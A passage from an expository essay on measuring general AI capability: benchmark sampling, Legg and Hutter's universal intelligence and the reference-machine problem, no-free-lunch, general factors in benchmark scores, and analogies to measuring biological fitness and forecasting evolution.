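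Dividing the gap exactly between sampling and scoring would require grading the same work under both rules, but sampling probably accounts for more of it. Much of the work that failed on the Remote Labor Index had missing parts or corrupted files, or was amateurish, and would also have lost a side-by-side comparison. The successes were mostly in audio, images, reports and data visualisation, and the written work among them is close to the tasks in GDPval.

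The weight given to each project affects the score even within one benchmark. Manus's 2.5% counts every project equally. If projects are weighted by what the clients had paid, its score is 1.2%, or about $1,700 worth of work out of $144,000, because it succeeded mainly on the cheaper projects.

Anyone making a forecast about "paid work" therefore has to specify which work they mean. GDPval is the better guide for an accountancy firm that writes clear instructions, while the Remote Labor Index is the better guide for an animation studio that wants to hand over whole projects. Neither test lets a person step in halfway, so neither measures how much faster the studio's animators would work with the same system's help.

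## Measures that average over all environments

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave different results partly because each sampled a different part of paid work. One remedy is to average over every possible environment instead of choosing which ones to include. Legg and Hutter gave a precise formula for such an average, but changing its weights can reverse the ranking of two systems.

### Universal intelligence

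Legg and Hutter treat an environment as something a computer program could simulate. On each turn, the agent sends an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent earns a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. But if both coins land heads 80% of the time, "one head" is right only 32% of the time and "two heads" 64%. An agent that keeps track of the tosses can learn to guess two heads instead.

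To measure how well an agent does across all such environments, they use the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ is its universal intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

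Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 would score 0.1 + 0.0125 + 0 = 0.1125. A specialist that earned the full reward in the ten-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. They rank it below a simple program that remembers which action has earned the most after each observation.

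The weights can't all be equal, because equal positive weights over infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If someone asks us to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, we say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to make similar guesses, and the weights ensure that preferring simple explanations raises its score on average.

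In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2008) questions this reasoning. Occam's razor is about answers, but the environments in a test are questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. Hibbard concedes that with infinitely many environments, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. Legg and Hutter also point out that an extremely complex environment can be easy, if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

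Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because nobody can compute K in general. Suppose you have a 100-bit program for some environment and want to know whether it is the shortest. You could run all the shorter programs, but some might still be running after a year, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The length of any program you find for the environment is an upper limit on K, but you usually can't be sure that no shorter program exists.

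Researchers can still approximate the measure. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a complexity measure that also counts running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure to build the C-Test, in which people or programs complete sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave reasonable results with human subjects, though it covers only prediction, not action.

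### The reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. A game of chess might take thousands of lines in one programming language and a single command in another designed for chess players. Legg and Hutter measure program length in the language of a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They call this machine the reference machine.

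Switching to another reference machine can increase K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. That bound is good enough for a rough estimate of complexity, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

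Hibbard showed that without some restriction on the machine, the effect can be arbitrarily large. For any environment, such as chess, one can design a machine that produces it from the one-bit program "1" and requires every other useful program to begin with a long string of zeros. Chess then has a weight of one half, and with ten or more zeros, all other environments together have a weight of less than one thousandth. With this machine, Deep Blue would score close to the maximum on the measure.

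In 2015, Hutter and another AI researcher, Jan Leike, proved a more general result about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI considers every environment that could have produced its observations so far, weights each by 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but by construction it has the highest possible universal intelligence if its weights come from the same reference machine as the measure's.

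Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, drop that condition. They give AIXI a machine that puts a large weight on an environment where departing from a fixed policy means zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy unless the policy's expected reward is already very low. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does so too, and is less accurate than a coin toss. Leike and Hutter prove that a badly chosen machine can bring AIXI arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Any policy that a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, can get a nearly perfect score under a suitable measure. They conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

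These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to accept only machines with a short translation to and from some ordinary machine. But somebody has to choose the ordinary machine, and the rule may not exclude much. An ordinary machine's programs need only about ten extra bits to run on a machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy until its expected reward falls below 0.001.

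"Entirely subjective" still seems too strong for how the measure would work in practice. The proofs show that some machine reverses the ranking, but not that switching between two everyday programming languages would change whether a capable learner scores higher than a program that does nothing. Once researchers fix the machine, the score is also as definite as the fitness of a moth on a given bark. Hibbard recommends using an ordinary numerical programming language, because its short programs tend to produce environments that resemble the physical world. This is sensible advice, but it means choosing weights that favour environments like our world, when the original aim was to avoid favouring any particular kind of environment.

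### No free lunch

If complexity is a questionable basis for weights, we could instead give every environment the same weight, at least when there are finitely many of them. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, with equal weights, all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, provided no algorithm tries the same option twice. This result is called the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, an algorithm that looks for the highest point in a landscape by walking uphill does no better, averaged over all possible landscapes, than one that walks downhill.

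A small prediction problem shows why. Suppose each of three points is labelled 0 or 1, which gives eight possible labellings. A predictor sees the first two labels and guesses the third. One rule is to repeat the label if the first two match and guess 0 otherwise. The opposite rule always makes the other guess.

| Labels shown | Copying rule guesses | Labelling it gets right | Labelling the opposite rule gets right |
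|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 111 | 110 |

Each rule is right for four of the eight labellings. Any other rule would do equally well, because whichever two labels the predictor sees, two labellings remain possible, one ending in 0 and the other in 1.

If the two constant labellings, 000 and 111, each count three times as much as each of the others, the total weight is 12. The copying rule then scores 3 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 8, or 8/12, and the opposite rule scores 4/12. If 001 and 110 had the triple weight instead, the opposite rule would win by the same margin. Copying can therefore be called better only relative to some choice of weights.

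Unequal weights aren't always enough to produce a ranking. If 000 and 001 have the triple weight, both rules still score 6/12, because the labels shown provide no information about the hidden one. One rule can do better than another only if the weights make the labels shown informative about the hidden ones, which equal weights never do. With twenty points there are about a million labellings, and most of them look like coin tosses.

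Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that act as well as predict. The environments are finite machines that never return to an earlier state, and all machines with the same number of states have the same weight. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the available rewards. Hibbard notes that the physical universe also seems never to return to an earlier state. But we can still learn from experience because new situations resemble old ones. Under these equal weights, an agent's past experience doesn't help it predict what will happen next.

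Some critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that it doesn't apply, because they don't weight environments equally. The theorem does rule out a ranking that favours no kind of environment over any other. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have since brought the theorem into an argument about whether general intelligence exists.

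### Real-world goals and environments

The AI researcher Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed making the choice of weights explicit. The result is a measure called pragmatic general intelligence, which Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, writes in essentially this form:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T)

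The weight of environment μ is ν(μ), and the weight of goal g within that environment is γ(g, μ). The term τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of length T and 0 if it doesn't. For example, τ is 0 if the goal is to grow a crop and T is an hour. V is how far the agent can be expected to achieve the goal in that time.

Suppose 60% of a company's work is in an office, split equally between writing reports and arranging meetings, and 40% is counting stock in a warehouse. A system succeeds at 90% of the reports, 70% of the meetings and 40% of the stock counts. It averages 80% on office work, so its score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. For a company with 40% office work and 60% warehouse work, the same system would score 0.56. Both scores are correct, and they differ only because the companies divide their work differently.

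Two systems can have the same average for different reasons, so Goertzel also defines intellectual breadth using entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread. Suppose there are four equally important kinds of task and all systems use the same resources. One system succeeds half the time on every kind, and another always succeeds on two kinds and always fails on the other two. Both average 50%, but the first has a breadth of 2 bits and the second 1 bit. A system that succeeds 5% of the time on all four kinds would also have a breadth of 2 bits, so breadth is useful only alongside the average. Goertzel doubts that any single number can capture intelligence.

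Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to the idea of a universal goal. They argue that any action that serves some goals will harm others, so an agent trying to achieve all of them at once would be absurd. Goertzel's agents avoid this problem because they receive their goals as instructions. An agent can be good at heating a room on Monday and cooling it on Tuesday, even though it couldn't do both at once. But the formula still takes the goals as given. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that much of intelligence consists of working out which problems to solve, and a test made up of ready-made tasks won't measure this.

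### Learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that average performance is the wrong thing to measure, however the tasks are weighted. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task they know about in advance. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

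Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. To compare two systems, we need to know what knowledge each started with, how much experience each had, and how much the new tasks differed from earlier ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge, and one masters an unfamiliar card game after 200 rounds while the other needs two million, the first is more intelligent in this respect, even though they end up playing equally well.

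Legg and Hutter's formula also gives higher scores to fast learners, because slow ones miss rewards while they learn. But Legg and Hutter don't think that using less computing power makes an agent more intelligent. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

Which of these definitions is more useful depends on what we want to forecast. If we want to know whether a system can take over an accountant's current work, it doesn't matter how much training data it needed. If the tax rules are about to change and there are few examples of the new ones, Chollet's efficiency may matter more than the system's score.

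Efficiency still depends on a choice of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. Chollet compares general intelligence with athletic fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so calling someone fit is useful. Human bodies can even climb Everest, although they evolved for the savannah, but the fittest athlete would die at once on Venus. Chollet thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited way, and proposes using human tasks as the reference for AI. Chollet's benchmark for this purpose, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), assumes only knowledge close to what people are born with.

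A human scope makes it possible to compare AI systems with people, but it leaves out skills that people lack. A system that quickly learned to predict protein shapes might do badly on puzzles designed for humans, so someone forecasting progress in drug discovery would need a different scope.

### An organism's total environment

Philosophers who treat fitness as a propensity can also average over many circumstances. An organism's total environment is everything it might encounter, with each possibility weighted by its probability. Suppose a pale moth has a 70% chance of resting on lichen, where its chance of surviving the day is 90%, and a 30% chance of resting on bare bark, where its chance of surviving is 80%. Its overall chance of surviving the day is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87%.

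This sum has the same form as Legg and Hutter's, but its weights describe the moth's surroundings. A biologist can watch where moths rest and discover that the 70% should have been 50%, whereas no observation could show in the same way that someone had chosen the wrong reference machine. The total environment also covers only what a moth might meet in a particular region over a particular period, which is much less than all possible environments.

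AI forecasters can get weights in a similar way, by recording what people use AI systems for. But people tend not to ask for things a system can't do. If 95% of requests today are for text and 5% are for video editing, users may have given up asking for video editing because the system is bad at it. A system that edited video better would get more of these requests, so the old weights would understate how useful it was.

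Forecasters can sometimes rank systems without knowing the exact weights. If system A succeeds at 80% of writing tasks and 60% of programming tasks, and system B at 70% and 50%, A has the higher average whatever the mix. This often works over a short list of real tasks, but never over all possible environments. Leike and Hutter prove that for any two policies that behave differently, there is an environment where the first does better and another where the second does. Even when each system is better at something, rough weights may be enough. If system C succeeds at 90% of writing tasks but only 30% of programming tasks, A still has the higher average unless writing makes up at least three-quarters of the work.

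## Whether one general factor explains AI test scores

Rough weights are enough when the same systems tend to do well at every kind of task. Psychologists found long ago that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call what the tests have in common *g*. *g* is a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation in scores across many tests. If AI scores have a strong general factor, forecasters can worry less about which tests they choose.

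### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Epoch AI's index assumes that there is such a factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the equation behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The S-shaped curve is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

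Suppose all slopes are 1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 88% on it has a capability of 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. If the same model scores 27% on a new benchmark, the new benchmark's difficulty is 3, because σ(2 − 3) is 0.27. A second model that scores 73% on the new benchmark then has a capability of 4, so it should score about 98% on the old benchmark, even if nobody has tested it on that benchmark.

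The original fit minimised the total squared error on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. Epoch AI fixes the zero and the unit of the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value, and that value can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds other models.

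One number per model summarises the scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. It predicted scores less well where companies seem to have specialised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Google's Gemini models scored higher.

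The index still depends on a choice of weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would in effect count it twice, even though no model's answers had changed. Existing benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and so does the index.

### Models from different years

Epoch AI's main evidence for a single factor is that models rank in a similar order on different benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks give the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.68 means that a model that outscores another on one benchmark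 also outscores it on the other about three-quarters of the time. In Hereford's transplant experiments, by contrast, the population that did better at one site also did better at the other slightly less than half the time.

These correlations depend heavily on which models researchers compare, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Models released years apart differ on nearly everything. METR's time-horizon results, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

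Suppose three generations of five models each take a mathematics test and a coding test. Every model beats all the models from earlier generations on both tests, but within each generation the coding ranking reverses the mathematics ranking, so the best at mathematics is the worst at coding. The rank correlation over all 15 models is still 0.79. Someone who knew only the mathematics scores could correctly predict that the newest generation codes better than the oldest, but a company that chose the top mathematics scorer among the newest five would pick the worst coder of the five.

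Newer models are better at most things, so a general factor found across a wide range of release dates isn't an illusion. But a correlation of 0.73 across such a range is much better evidence for comparing models from different years than for comparing current rivals.

### Acquisition and allocation

In *Is there a g factor for fitness?*, a chapter of Bock, Goode and Webb's *The Nature of Intelligence* (2000), the geneticist David Houle proposed a biological explanation of why a general factor might be strong in one group and weak in another. If the organisms that survive best also tend to leave the most offspring, there is a general factor for fitness, which Houle called *f*.

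Houle imagined a simple creature that feeds only as a larva and lives off its stores as an adult. Some of its genes affect how much it acquires, and others affect how it divides this between survival and reproduction. Suppose one adult has 10 units and another has 6, and each spends half on armour and half on eggs. The first is better at both, so differences in acquisition create positive correlations between survival and reproduction. Now suppose both have 10 units, but one spends 7 on armour and the other 7 on eggs. Each is better at one thing, so differences in allocation create negative correlations.

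Natural selection tends to remove genes for poor acquisition, because organisms that carry them do worse at everything, whereas several ways of dividing the same resources may be equally fit. In what Houle called the "optimal world", selection has removed these genes and only the trade-offs are left. In the "cruel world", mutations and changes in the environment keep producing organisms that are worse at everything, so *f* persists.

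There is evidence both that the components of fitness rise and fall together and that some trade off against others. Houle and colleagues let fruit flies accumulate mutations for 44 generations without natural selection. The correlations among fertility, lifespan and other components of fitness were all positive, from 0.45 to 0.88, and none differed significantly from 1. Mutation also creates a strong positive correlation between a fly's chance of reaching adulthood and its speed of development, but in a natural population, where selection had acted, that correlation was close to zero. A review of many species found that about 40% of the correlations between such traits were negative. Even the best data set, on 65,000 flies, was hard to interpret, and Houle concluded that the balance between these two patterns was unclear.

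AI models released years apart differ largely in acquisition, because the newer ones have had more computing power and better training methods. Models that rival companies release around the same time, on similar budgets, probably differ more in allocation, meaning which skills their developers chose to work on. If so, the general factor should be strong among models from different years and weaker among the leading models at any given time.

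### Claudiness

Epoch AI has found some signs of allocation in its own data. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains.

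The first component explained about half of the variation, which is only just enough to call it a general factor. Its main weights were all positive and of similar size, as we would expect of general capability. But Burnham had to fill in missing scores using the most similar cases in the data, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

The second component gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's. Burnham named it "Claudiness". It was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but it matches Anthropic's focus on coding and other long tasks.

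Burnham asked whether the general component is "deep" or "contingent", two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. If it is deep, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. If it is contingent, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on them all.

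The difference matters for forecasting. Suppose next year's models are better at mathematics, coding and law. If the factor is deep, they will probably also be better at planning a bus timetable, which no developer has worked on, but if it is contingent, we have little reason to expect that. Burnham took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. A good test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for, but outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

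### Which models and which tests

Researchers disagree about how many factors explain AI test scores. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival way of measuring AI, lists the conflicting results: David Ilić found one factor in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in the same year, and Burnham found two. Kearns found either one or three in the same data, depending on the statistical assumptions.

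The factors found depend partly on which models are sampled, because factor analysis detects only differences between them. If every model in a sample can spell, spelling explains none of the variation, so it won't show up as a factor. The same is true of reading a clock if none of them can do it. Once developers release a few models that can, a clock-reading factor may appear, even though the older models haven't changed. Psychologists have less trouble with this because the human population changes slowly and they have spent decades broadening their tests.

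The number of factors therefore depends on the sample of models and tests, and last year's answer may not hold for next year's models. A factor can still be useful while the sample stays similar. The ADeLe Team goes further and calls it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying capabilities while also calling their abilities "jagged", meaning very uneven. But abilities can still be very uneven when one factor accounts for half of the variation.

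### Tasks that people find easy

A single scale fails more clearly when it has to cover people as well as AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on Chollet's ARC puzzles but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale gives each test one difficulty for everyone, so it can't rank GPQA as harder than ARC for people but easier for those models.

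In 2026, researchers rebuilt the index with four abilities per test-taker instead of one. Each benchmark had a weight for each ability, and strength in one ability could make up for weakness in another. The researchers included nine groups of people, from the average person to committees of experts. They used Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each ability. The new version was much better than a one-ability version at predicting scores that the researchers had left out.

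The four abilities were named after the benchmarks that depended on them most. On "scientific knowledge and reasoning", the best models of August 2026 were ahead of every human group. On "agentic capabilities", which covers long tasks such as those in the Remote Labor Index, they were roughly level with a skilled generalist. On "fluid intelligence", which covers abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of the average person but behind experts. The fourth ability covered old question-and-answer tests that nobody had given to the newest models.

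These four abilities depend partly on the researchers' assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models were still behind the average person on abstract puzzles.

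Another approach is to borrow the list of abilities from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from about a century of factor analyses of human tests. Each ability is worth ten points.

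| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Developers have released much stronger models since then, but the table shows that progress can be general while abilities remain very uneven. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability in the table, yet it got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

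The total score depends on how much weight each ability gets. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can score nine points for speed even if it cannot retain anything new from one session to the next, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the ordinary average. With a geometric mean, GPT-5's total would be zero, because one of its ten ability scores is zero. That total would be right for work that requires every ability, but far too low for work that requires only a few.

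### Rating what each question requires

To forecast performance on a particular task, one needs to know which abilities the task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a set of 18 scales for rating what a task demands. The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how long the task would take a competent person. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, usually from 0 to 5 on each scale. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people who had discussed and rated a sample of the questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.86.

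They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that are no harder on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the testers had added thousands more questions at level 5, its percentage would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't have changed it either. (A different set of scales would have, so this approach also depends on choices that people make.)

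To test the scales, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. When the program compared a question the model got right with one it got wrong, it gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time if it had trained on similar questions, 81% if the whole task was new to it, and 75% if the whole benchmark was new. Guessing would score 50%, and so would using the model's average score, because it is the same for every question. A language model they trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text did equally well on familiar tasks, but scored 79% on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks.

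This is good evidence that abilities measured on some tasks carry over to others, and that they carry over less well as the tasks become less familiar. It's weaker evidence that forecasters need to measure 18 abilities, because six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set, and none of the rival methods used a single rating of overall difficulty.

The ratings suggest that benchmarks also correlate because many of them test more than their names imply. One set of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but it also requires reading comprehension and several kinds of knowledge. If a law test and a mathematics test both require careful reading, a model that becomes a better reader will improve on both, even if its legal and mathematical skills are unrelated.

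### Yeast in 45 environments

In *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020) tested how far we can trust a general factor outside the conditions in which we found it. They used 292 yeast mutants that had adapted to scarce glucose. Each mutant carried a DNA barcode, so the researchers could grow them all together with their ancestor and calculate each one's relative fitness from how quickly its barcode became more or less common. They did this in 45 environments, 25 of which were the same as the original conditions or very close to them. The other 20 were substantially different, with changes such as added salt or drugs, or a longer wait between feeds.

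Their model resembles the ones that AI researchers use for benchmarks:

f_ij = p_i1 e_1j + p_i2 e_2j + … + p_ik e_kj

A mutant's fitness in an environment is the sum of its values on the hidden traits, each multiplied by that trait's weight in the environment. Suppose mutant A has trait values of 2 and −1, and mutant B has 1.5 and 1. At home, where the weights are 1 and 0.05, A has a fitness of 1.95 and B has 1.55. In salt, where the weights are 0.1 and 1, A has −0.8 and B has 1.15. The ranking reverses because the second trait, on which B scores higher, has much more weight in salt than at home.

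The real yeast behaved much like this. In the 25 similar environments, a single component, roughly each mutant's average fitness, accounted for 95% of the variation. The researchers detected seven more components, the smallest three of which together accounted for only about 1%. They then used 60 of the mutants to estimate the weights for each of the 20 different environments, and predicted the fitness of the other 232.

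With all eight components, the predictions explained between 29% and 95% of the variation, depending on the environment. With only the general component, they were sometimes useless. In strong salt, the general component predicted fitness worse than assuming that every mutant had the average fitness, while all eight components explained 72% of the variation. When the yeast were fed every six days instead of every two, five components explained 25% of the variation and eight explained 46%, so the three that had seemed negligible in the home environment accounted for almost half of the variation explained.

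In *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments*, Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2026) followed this up with about 4,000 mutants. They made roughly 20 small changes to each of three base environments: feeding every two days, feeding every day, and added salt. For mutants that had evolved with feeding every two days, three or four hidden traits were enough to describe the effects of these changes in each base environment. But the traits only partly overlapped between base environments, so those inferred in one predicted results less well in another. In their commentary *Does adaption require a complex symphony*, Udekwu and Marx (2026) emphasize the encouraging result that so few traits make growth in different environments fairly predictable.

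The general component explained about half the variation in Burnham's data and 95% in the yeast data, yet the yeast component still failed to predict fitness in salt. A strong general factor across existing benchmarks therefore can't guarantee good forecasts for work that differs from all of them. The yeast experiments also suggest a remedy. An insurer that wants to know how forty models would handle its claims could test ten of them, estimate from the results how much each ability matters for claims, and then predict the other thirty models' performance from their ability profiles.

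## How well fitness predicts evolution

The yeast researchers could predict growth in salt partly because they controlled the amount of salt. Outside the laboratory, biologists must forecast evolution in environments they don't control, which may change during the period they are forecasting. Their forecasts for wild animals, plants and viruses have ranged from excellent to little better than chance.

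### From fitness to a forecast

To predict how a trait such as beak depth will change, biologists need to know how the trait varies with fitness and how closely offspring resemble their parents. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, combines the two:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z) / w̄ + mean(w · d) / w̄

Here Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next, z is a parent's trait value, w is its number of offspring and w̄ is the average number of offspring. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if parents with higher trait values tend to leave more offspring. The term d is the difference between the average trait value of a parent's offspring and the parent's own value.

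Suppose four pairs of finches have beaks that average 8, 9, 10 and 11 mm deep, and raise 0, 2, 2 and 4 chicks respectively. The average over the four pairs is 9.5 mm. If we count each pair once for every chick it raised, the average is 10.25 mm. Biologists call the difference of 0.75 mm the selection differential, S. It is the first term of the equation (a covariance of 1.5 divided by an average of 2 chicks).

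The chicks won't average 10.25 mm, though, because some of their parents' extra depth came from things like a good diet, which chicks don't inherit. The breeder's equation allows for this:

R = h² S

R is the response to selection, and h² is the heritability, the share of a trait's variation that parents reliably pass on. If h² is 0.4, the response is 0.3 mm and the chicks should average 9.8 mm. The second term of the Price equation would then be −0.45 mm.

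The Price equation is true by definition, so it always gives the exact change between two generations that have already been measured, but it can't predict that change beforehand. To forecast with it, biologists have to estimate the fitness of parents that haven't bred yet and guess how the offspring will differ from them. For the breeder's equation, they estimate S from the parents' breeding success and h² from how closely relatives resemble one another, and both values may change with the environment. They must also assume that deep beaks cause the extra chicks. If good territories produce both deep beaks and large broods, S could still be 0.75 mm, but beaks might not evolve.

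The trait can also be fitness itself. Suppose half the families in a population leave one offspring per member and the other half leave three, and that offspring inherit the whole difference. The average is 2. In the next generation, three-quarters of the population comes from the families that leave three, so the average rises to 2.5, an increase of 25%. Divided by the original average, the fitness of the two halves was 0.5 and 1.5, which has a variance of 0.25, equal to the increase. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher derived the rule that selection raises average fitness each generation by a proportion equal to the heritable variance in relative fitness. If biologists can estimate that variance, they can predict how fast a population should adapt.

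### Wild animals and plants

In wild vertebrates, traits often fail to change as the breeder's equation predicts. Biologists have found many examples of selection acting on heritable traits but little conclusive evidence that those traits are evolving, a mismatch they call the stasis paradox. Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017) discuss this paradox in *Bigger Is Fitter?*, their study of a wild rodent population that was evolving towards lower body mass even though heavier animals tended to be fitter.

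One possible reason is that selection acts on many traits at once, so a forecast based on one trait leaves out the others. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals*, avoided this problem by estimating Fisher's variance for fitness as a whole. They used lifetime offspring counts for 249,430 animals from 19 bird and mammal populations, which biologists had followed for 11 to 63 years. The average estimate was 0.185 (95% credible interval 0.088 to 0.303), about twice the average of earlier estimates.

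In half of the populations, the variance was at least 0.10, so selection should have been raising average fitness by at least 10% per generation. At 10% per generation, fitness would be about 2.6 times as high after ten generations, and the population would be growing extremely fast. None of the 19 populations grew that fast. The researchers conclude that harmful mutations, immigration or worsening environments cancelled out the gains, and that nobody can use their estimates to project whether these populations will survive.

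That explanation is plausible but hard to check, because nobody measured the opposing processes separately. The populations would have looked the same if the estimates had been much too high. Such estimates can be uncertain even with good data. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) used 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns. Its estimates of the heritable variance in lifetime fitness were close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a meaningful amount.

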